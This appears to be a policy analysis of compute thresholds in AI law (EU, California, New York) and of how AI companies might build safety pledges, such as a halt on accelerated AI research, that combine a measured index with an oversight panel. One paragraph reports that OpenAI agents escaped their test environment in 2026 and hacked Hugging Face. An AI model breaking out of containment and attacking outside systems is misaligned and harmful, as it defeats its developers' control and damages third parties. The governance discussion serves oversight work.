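President Joe Biden introduced the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above that threshold and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. EvolutionaryScale, a biology company, reported using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its protein model ESM3 in 2024. That is over ten times the biological threshold but about a hundredth of the general one, so the general threshold alone would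 not have covered it.

The order let the Secretary of Commerce update both figures, but President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the department had finished its rule on regular reporting. The 10²⁶ figure outlasted the order because state legislatures adopted it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report with each new model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year (National Law Review).

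Revenue is a proxy for how easily a company can afford the paperwork and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but sells nothing escapes the heaviest duties, however powerful its models are. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation, so a developer above the threshold can't seek an exemption by arguing that its model is harmless, and the state can't add a dangerous model that falls below it.

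New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a test of how much a developer had spent on computing. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, because a FLOP count alone can miss such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law replaces the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

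| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, open to rebuttal and designation | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
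| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

A law can cover the right company but not the incidents people worry about. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This may be because the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as an incident only if it results in death or injury. Changing the law's compute threshold would not make such an incident reportable.

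### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models soon outperformed. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which beat it, took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Better data and longer training made up for Llama's smaller size.

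Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended the thresholds that year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy and shouldn't determine on its own which safeguards a model needs. They proposed using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then testing what those models can do to decide which safeguards they need. A false trigger would be a minor burden, because the developer would only have to show that the model is harmless.

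Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as a filter supports a duty to notify better than it supports existing laws. In the EU, the full set of duties applies as soon as a model passes the threshold. California decides which developers its law covers without a closer review. A filter can also miss models it should catch, and newer techniques have made this more likely.

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics contest, about the same as OpenAI's o1, then one of the most advanced models available. It did this with about a third of the compute at which the EU would presume such abilities. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training rewards the successful attempts. This added only about 5% to the chip-hours, for a total of roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

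DeepSeek then used 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own answers, to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 72.6% on the same contest. A model of that size scored only 47% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. The distillation probably added less than 1% to the smaller model's total compute, so a large gain in ability would barely change its FLOP count. The EU wouldn't count the larger model's training toward that total, even if it took 10²⁶ FLOP.

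Reinforcement learning on a larger scale can push a model over the threshold after its main training is finished. Suppose the model with 70 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of practice answers and learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes six. That adds 8 × 70 billion × 10 trillion, or 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which raises the total from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The EU counts this computation, so a developer has to keep a running total for as long as it works on the model.

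A law that counts only training compute leaves out the computation used when people run the model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when given 172 times as much computation to solve them. Its training compute was the same in both cases. A developer can therefore sell a stronger service without getting closer to the threshold.

Despite these examples, Heim and Koessler's compute filter still works well for finding the companies at the frontier. The largest developers still use enormous amounts of compute, and a law that covers them will cover most of the strongest models. The filter works much less well as a guarantee that everything below the threshold is safe.

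### Should the threshold rise or fall?

The French and German governments want the EU to raise its threshold, while Hooker's examples suggest lowering it. They differ partly because the threshold can serve two purposes, one better served by a higher threshold and the other by a lower one.

A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as the leaders use more compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now. But a threshold meant to catch models that can do a certain kind of harm should fall as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, abilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take less than 10²⁴ by December 2026.

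The AI Act's wording supports a higher threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Its purpose of preventing large-scale harm partly supports a lower one, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better model. But defences may improve in the meantime, and regulators with limited staff probably do more good by studying the newest models first.

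A threshold can also move automatically, for example by covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will pass a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Its median forecast for the moving threshold is 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep a regulator's workload steady. However, developers would need to know how much compute their rivals had used to be sure whether the law covered their own models, and rivals often keep that secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing the compute used in the largest run once a year.

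### Who should be able to change the figure

The EU lets its Commission change the threshold without a new law because lawmakers expected the technology to advance faster than they could legislate. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. If the leading training runs grow fourfold each year, their size relative to the threshold increases 1.4 times during a three-month wait and 16 times during a two-year delay in making the decision.

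So far the delay has come from deciding whether to revise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although dozens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10²⁵ at the end of July.

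California's legislature, by contrast, kept the power to change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier draft let the state's Attorney General do so by regulation. To satisfy opponents, legislators removed that provision and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

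Taking discretion away from officials limits how often lobbyists can reopen a question, though they can still lobby the legislature while it writes the law. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a legislature that has fought over a threshold once may not want to do so again.

California uses an annual review instead. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Compute meets those criteria much better than any test of ability does, so the review is more likely to change the compute threshold than to replace compute as the proxy.

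A better law would give one agency the Commission's power to change the threshold and the kind of deadline that California's department faces, since neither body has both. Each year the agency would have to change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it. Developers who have already planned their computing would lose little certainty if a lower threshold applied only to training runs that start at least six months after the agency's decision.

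Letting officials designate a single model is riskier than letting them change the threshold. They can't easily use a new threshold to punish or favour one company, because it affects every developer. A company whose model is designated will also lobby hard and may sue. The AI Act limits this risk by listing the criteria for designation and letting the developer ask for a reassessment after six months. Officials still need the power to designate models, because otherwise they couldn't cover one like R1, which falls below the threshold.

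Raising a threshold can also hurt safety less than critics fear if the duties it removes are mostly paperwork. Lowering one can cost more than supporters expect, as David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, argued in November 2026 about a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵. He said small developers would find the fixed costs of compliance harder to bear than large ones would. A light duty to notify at 10²⁵, with heavier duties at a higher level, would answer much of that objection.

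The more severe a legal consequence is, the less a FLOP count alone can justify it. In November 2026, a report for Governor Newsom recommended letting California order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The state can use training compute to decide which companies to watch, but officials would need other evidence to decide that a model had become dangerous enough to shut down.

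## How to combine a measurement with a judge

A state uses a combined criterion if it chooses which AI companies to watch by their training compute, then uses other evidence to decide whether a model is dangerous. People who write bets or company policies can combine a measurement with a judge in other ways. Each way guards against a different mistake, and some create new ones.

### Five ways to divide the work

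The most familiar combination lets a measurement decide unless a judge finds that the result would defeat the commitment's purpose. The EU's presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is close to this. The override protects against a measurement that no longer tracks what the commitment's makers cared about, whichever way it errs. But anyone who dislikes a result will argue that it defeats the purpose, so the drafter should list the grounds for an override, such as leaked test questions, and require the challenger to prove one.

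A measurement can also be used only to start a review. This protects against false triggers because the measurement alone leads to nothing drastic, so the drafter can set a low threshold. It protects less well against missed triggers, since a reviewer under pressure can end every review with a "no". *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, puts the pause before the review. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities first stops the relevant work, and resumes only when it has made the work safe enough. Because the work is paused during the review, a slow review hurts the developer more than the public.

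A third option is to let a judge tighten the criterion but not loosen it. The judge can declare the condition met before the measurement reaches the threshold, but can't excuse anyone once it has, so lobbying for an excuse is pointless. Anthropic has a similar power over itself. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy doesn't require a pause.

An invented example shows when it helps to bar the judge from loosening commitments. Suppose there are 100 commitments, and the event has happened in 50 of them. The measurement is wrong 20% of the time in both directions. The judge corrects half of the errors they are allowed to correct, but wrongly declares the condition met in 5% of the cases correctly measured as unmet. A judge who may also loosen commitments wrongly declares the condition unmet in 10% of the cases correctly measured as met.

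| | Missed triggers | False triggers | Harm if both are equally bad | Harm if a missed trigger is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge may only tighten | 5 | 12 | 17 | 32 |
| Judge may tighten or loosen | 9 | 7 | 16 | 43 |

Letting the judge set aside a trigger that the measurement has registered is slightly useful in a bet, where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In a safety promise, it does harm unless the judge wrongly excuses fewer than about 3% of real triggers. That accuracy is hard to expect from a judge when confirming a trigger would cost a company millions.

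Drafters can also limit the judge to choosing between two written readings. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) requires each outside reviewer who settles split votes on credit default swaps to pick one of the competing answers "without alteration". This prevents a judge from inventing a third meaning that nobody planned for.

The reviewers used this procedure in December 2025 for the packaging company Ardagh. Enough of its lenders had agreed to swap debt for shares to make the deal binding on the rest, but it remained subject to conditions until 12 November. The committee split over whether a credit event had occurred before then, and most members who voted thought it had not. The three reviewers unanimously sided with the minority, according to *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions*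 (Arnold, 2025), an account from the law firm that argued for "yes". The ruling affected about 1,100 contracts covering more than $3.5 billion of debt. Many traders must have been surprised, although they could have read both possible answers beforehand.

Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace was ambiguous, and it too could have included two written meanings for a judge to choose between. The pace could be that of progress in AI's abilities or of researchers' work, and one can double when the other doesn't. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI that made staff work four times as fast would make progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Drafters who notice such an ambiguity should normally choose one meaning. Leaving the choice to a judge makes sense when they can't agree, or when they expect later events to show which meaning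 is more useful.

The last combination is scheduled revision, in which a judge replaces or recalibrates the measure on fixed dates. This protects against saturation and other ways a measure becomes less useful over time. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic instead promised to re-evaluate the thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards. A fixed date is safer because a company can't bring the revision forward when a result looks inconvenient.

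### One promise in three forms

Suppose that in January 2027 an AI company promises to halt internal use of models it has not released to the public for 90 days if, before 2032, AI doubles the pace of AI research compared with 2026. An older baseline might trigger the halt at once, because METR thinks that Anthropic's pace had probably about doubled by October 2026. The fictional Institute for Model Testing publishes a Research Pace Index, which divides the progress in AI's abilities over the past 12 months by the progress in 2026.

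The fixed form relies on the index alone:

> We will halt internal use of new models for 90 days if the Institute for Model Testing publishes a Research Pace Index of 2.0 or higher before 1 January 2032.

The judged form relies on a panel:

> We will halt internal use of new models for 90 days if, before 1 January 2032, at least two of the three scientists on a panel find that AI has probably doubled the pace of progress in AI's abilities since 2026. A named university will appoint the panel, which will meet every January and July.

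The combined form uses both:

> We will halt internal use of new models for 90 days if, before 1 January 2032, the index is above 2.2, unless we prove to the panel that AI caused less than half of the increase. If the index is from 1.8 to 2.2, or no longer exists, the panel will decide by majority. The panel may also find the condition met at any time if all three members agree. We will not start using another new model internally while the panel is considering a question.

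The table follows all three through five possible futures.

| Future | Right result | Fixed | Judged | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute discontinues the index in 2029, and AI doubles the pace in 2030 | Halt | No halt | Halt | Halt |
| The index peaks at 1.97 | Unclear | No halt | Depends on the panel | Depends on the panel, after a wait |
| Extra compute alone doubles the pace, and the index reaches 2.3 | No halt | Halt | No halt | No halt, if the company can prove the cause |
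| AI plainly doubles the pace in early 2031, but the index doesn't show it until 2032 | Halt | No halt | Halt in July 2031 | Halt within weeks, if the panel is unanimous |
| The panel closes in 2029, and AI doubles the pace in 2030, with the index at 2.1 | Halt | Halt | No halt | Deadlock |

**If the index is discontinued**, the fixed form misses the trigger because no number is published. The other two forms leave the question to the panel, which would probably look for another index. The panel's choice of index could decide the outcome, because indexes disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in only three of the four measures of AI ability it examined.

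An estimate of 1.97, the figure that caused the argument over Anthropic's August report, is too close to 2 for any index to distinguish them. The fixed form at least gives an answer at once. The combined form makes the company wait for a panel, which is worthwhile only if the panel can see evidence that the index leaves out, such as the company's internal data. With only the index, the panel's verdict will be no more reliable than the fixed form's.

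In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace takes an 81-fold gain in effective compute. If algorithms still improve threefold, doubling the pace through extra compute alone would require computation to grow 27-fold in a single year. One company might manage that by taking over a huge data centre, but it would be very hard for the whole industry.

A mixture of causes is far more likely. If computation and algorithms each improve ninefold, each accounts for half of the acceleration, and the combined form's test of "less than half" becomes hard to decide. It is harder still because some of the better algorithms will have come from running more experiments on the extra chips. Cotra reads METR's findings about Anthropic as such a mixture, in which several causes may have started the acceleration and AI now sustains most of it.

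The company also has to decide why it cares about the cause of a speedup. If the halt is meant to give people time to check models that are arriving too fast, it doesn't matter whether chips or AI researchers sped them up, and the fixed form's "false" trigger is correct. The judged and combined forms would then both be wrong, because they include a condition about AI's contribution that the halt's purpose doesn't require.

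**The data lag by a year.** If AI progress is twice as fast, a year's delay equals two years of ordinary progress. Shorter delays already happen. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had to rely on outsiders' estimates for Anthropic's Mythos model because Epoch hadn't yet published an official score for it on its 37-benchmark index.

The combined form can take effect fastest here, but it is more likely than the judged form to fail. Suppose each panel member independently has a 90% chance of recognising the event. All three will recognise it 73% of the time (0.9³), and at least two will 97% of the time. The company required unanimity to keep the panel from acting rashly before the index moved, but that requirement creates a 27% chance of missing an event that is plain to most experts.

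**The panel no longer exists.** The combined form does worst in this case. The index stands at 2.1, which would be a trigger under the fixed form, but under the combined form the panel must decide any value up to 2.2. The company also promised not to introduce another new model while a question is pending, and this question will never be resolved. The 90-day halt has therefore become permanent, and the company's lawyers will soon argue that the whole promise has lapsed.

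Judges can become unavailable. According to ISDA's *DC Review Consultation Webinar*, fewer firms are willing to sit on the committees for credit default swaps than when the committees began, even though they serve a very large market. One sentence would have prevented the deadlock: "If no panel can sit within 30 days, an index of 2.0 or higher counts as meeting the condition."

If the index and the panel each have a 3% chance of closing in any year, there is a 26% chance that at least one will close within five years, but only a 2% chance that both will. A combined form that lets each method replace the other fails completely only if both are gone. Without that provision, it is exposed to much of the 26% risk. These figures assume that the two risks are independent, so the institute that publishes the index shouldn't also appoint the panel.

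The judged form does nearly as well as the combined one in the table, partly because a measurement breaks in most of these futures. If the index simply rose from 1.0 to 1.4 over five years, all three forms would give the right answer, but the judged form would need about ten meetings, and each would be an opportunity for lobbying.

### When someone disputes the result

A combined criterion produces more arguments than a fixed one, because people can dispute both the number and whether the judge should get involved. The company's promise could include a timetable like this:

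| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A challenger sends notice of the clause in question, the result claimed and the date to which it applies. From now on, no further new model goes into internal use |
| 10 | Both sides hand over their evidence and say which facts they accept |
| 30 | The panel publishes its decision and reasons |
| 40 | Last day to ask for a review |
| 60 | A second panel picks one of the two positions, and its choice is final |

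The notice should give a date because the facts may change during the dispute. In the Ardagh case, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Decision* (2025) covered the same question as of four dates between 7 October and 5 November. A "no" for the first date would have left the question open for the later dates.

More than one body should be able to send a notice. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so when the risk report came out. If the trust had been the only possible challenger, nobody else could have started a dispute. But if anyone could freeze a company's new models by sending a notice, its competitors would do so. The promise should name a handful of challengers and require any that loses to wait six months before trying again, unless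 the index has moved.

Disclosure needs a cut-off date, or the evidence will keep changing while the panel reads it. The reviewers for credit default swaps may consider only what was available when the committee voted. If important new information appears, the question can go back to the committee. Bloomberg Government's *CDS Panel Gets Another Question on Ardagh After Results Notice* (2025) describes how the committee withdrew a question from review to consider later questions, which included newer information from the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* handles the same problem by linking one version of the review to Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and explaining in an appendix how the versions differ.

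The promise should also settle in advance what the panel may publish. Anthropic could veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues wrote. Even if a company never uses such a veto, readers can't know what the reviewers would have written without it. Where secrecy is unavoidable, the panel can follow METR, which published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The panel should also avoid private conversations with one side. Under the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' rules, reviewers can't speak to one side's advocate unless the other side has had the chance to take part.

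The rule that applies until the final decision often matters more than the decision itself, because it determines who gains from delay. Under its policy in 2025, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stricter safeguards than the company could provide immediately. The company then has to judge what is acceptable when it most wants to continue. The freeze in the timetable is easier to check. It is also milder than the full halt, since staff can keep using the new models they already have. A company that expects to lose could start the full halt at once and count those days towards the 90 days.

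A 30-day deadline is realistic only if the panel already has access to the company's data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's study drew on data the company provided over about 11 weeks. A panel starting without data would need nearly that long, so it should receive the main figures every quarter, whether or not anyone has complained.

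If the panel needs more time, it should publicly set a new date. In the Ardagh case, for example, all 11 voting members of the committee agreed on 25 November 2025 to a hearing on 9 December and a deadline of 16 December, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025). The committee ruled a day before the deadline. The panel must also disclose how each member voted and explain the members' reasoning, including any dissent, in a single summary.

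One review of a decision is enough. The Ardagh case shows that a review can be worth having, since reviewers new to the case all rejected the view that most of the committee had held. A second review would mostly favor whichever side could afford to continue. Under the swap rules, if the reviewers miss their deadline, the process starts again with a new panel and could in theory never end. The company's promise should instead let the first panel's decision stand if the second panel is late.

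Voiding a bet or a promise should be a last resort. Two bettors can take back their stakes if the measure and the judge no longer exist, or if nobody can establish a fact the result depends on. But voiding a safety promise releases the company from it, which is the most the company could have won by disputing the result. If the index and the panel no longer exist and nobody has replaced either within 90 days, the company could carry out the halt once and write a new promise during the halt. This would give it a good reason to maintain both. Neither a bet nor a promise should become void because the consequence turned out to be more expensive than its makers expected.

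### Does an override bring the discretion back?

One objection to a combined criterion is that people choose a number to remove discretion, and an override restores it. If the panel can set aside an index of 2.3, the company has as much reason to lobby the panel as it would if there were no index.

The objection holds against a general power to depart from the number whenever the result seems wrong, but it is much weaker against a limited override. In the combined form, if the value is above 2.2, the company can avoid a halt only by proving one specific fact, and the panel cannot accept inconvenience as an excuse. Values well below the band need no hearing unless someone claims that the index has missed the event.

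A numerical threshold with no override still leaves the company discretion if the company can rewrite it. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If he is right, the company is choosing between a written override that an outside panel controls and an unwritten one that it controls itself. The written one is better because readers can see when and why the panel uses it.

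Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why its case is special. A judge who may only tighten the commitment comes closest to this, but will cause some pointless halts. That is probably acceptable for a 90-day halt but not for a permanent ban on a product, where the company should be able to prove that the trigger was false. Two people betting on a government statistic that neither can influence have little need for an override unless the statistic disappears or a revision could change the winner. The August 2026 growth bet limits overrides to roughly those cases.

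### Is amending a promise the same as breaking it?

Long-term commitments need a way to change, but changes disappoint people who relied on the old text. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions.

A company that follows its own amendment procedure hasn't breached the text, but if it removes a duty just before that duty would bind, people who relied on the duty are no better off than if the company had broken its word. Whether a change revises a promise or escapes it depends mostly on when the change is made and who has to agree to it. Anthropic's present policy is weak on timing because Anthropic promises only to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date", so a weaker threshold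 can apply on the day outsiders first read it.

The company in the example could adopt stricter rules:

- A change that makes the halt more likely can take effect immediately.
- A change that makes it less likely takes effect after six months and needs the approval of the university that appoints the panel.
- No change of that second kind can begin while a dispute is pending or the index is above 1.5.
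- The old text still governs anything that happened before the change took effect.
- With each change, the company publishes how the most recent readings would have come out under both texts.

The fifth rule would catch amendments that look like clarifications. Anthropic called its April 2026 edits minor and wrote that they didn't significantly change the policy's substance. One of them ruled out the reading of a doubled pace that would have been easier to meet, though Anthropic may well have meant the stricter reading all along. Even so, a clarification that could change the result of a foreseeable case needs the same notice to outsiders, and the same approval from them, as any other amendment.

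These rules would sometimes keep a bad threshold in force for months. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must be able to relax their rules on good evidence, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but thinks the bar should be much higher when an event is already pending. A company that finds a mistake while an event is pending can still ask the panel for an override on one of the listed grounds. The panel would then decide only that case, without changing the text.
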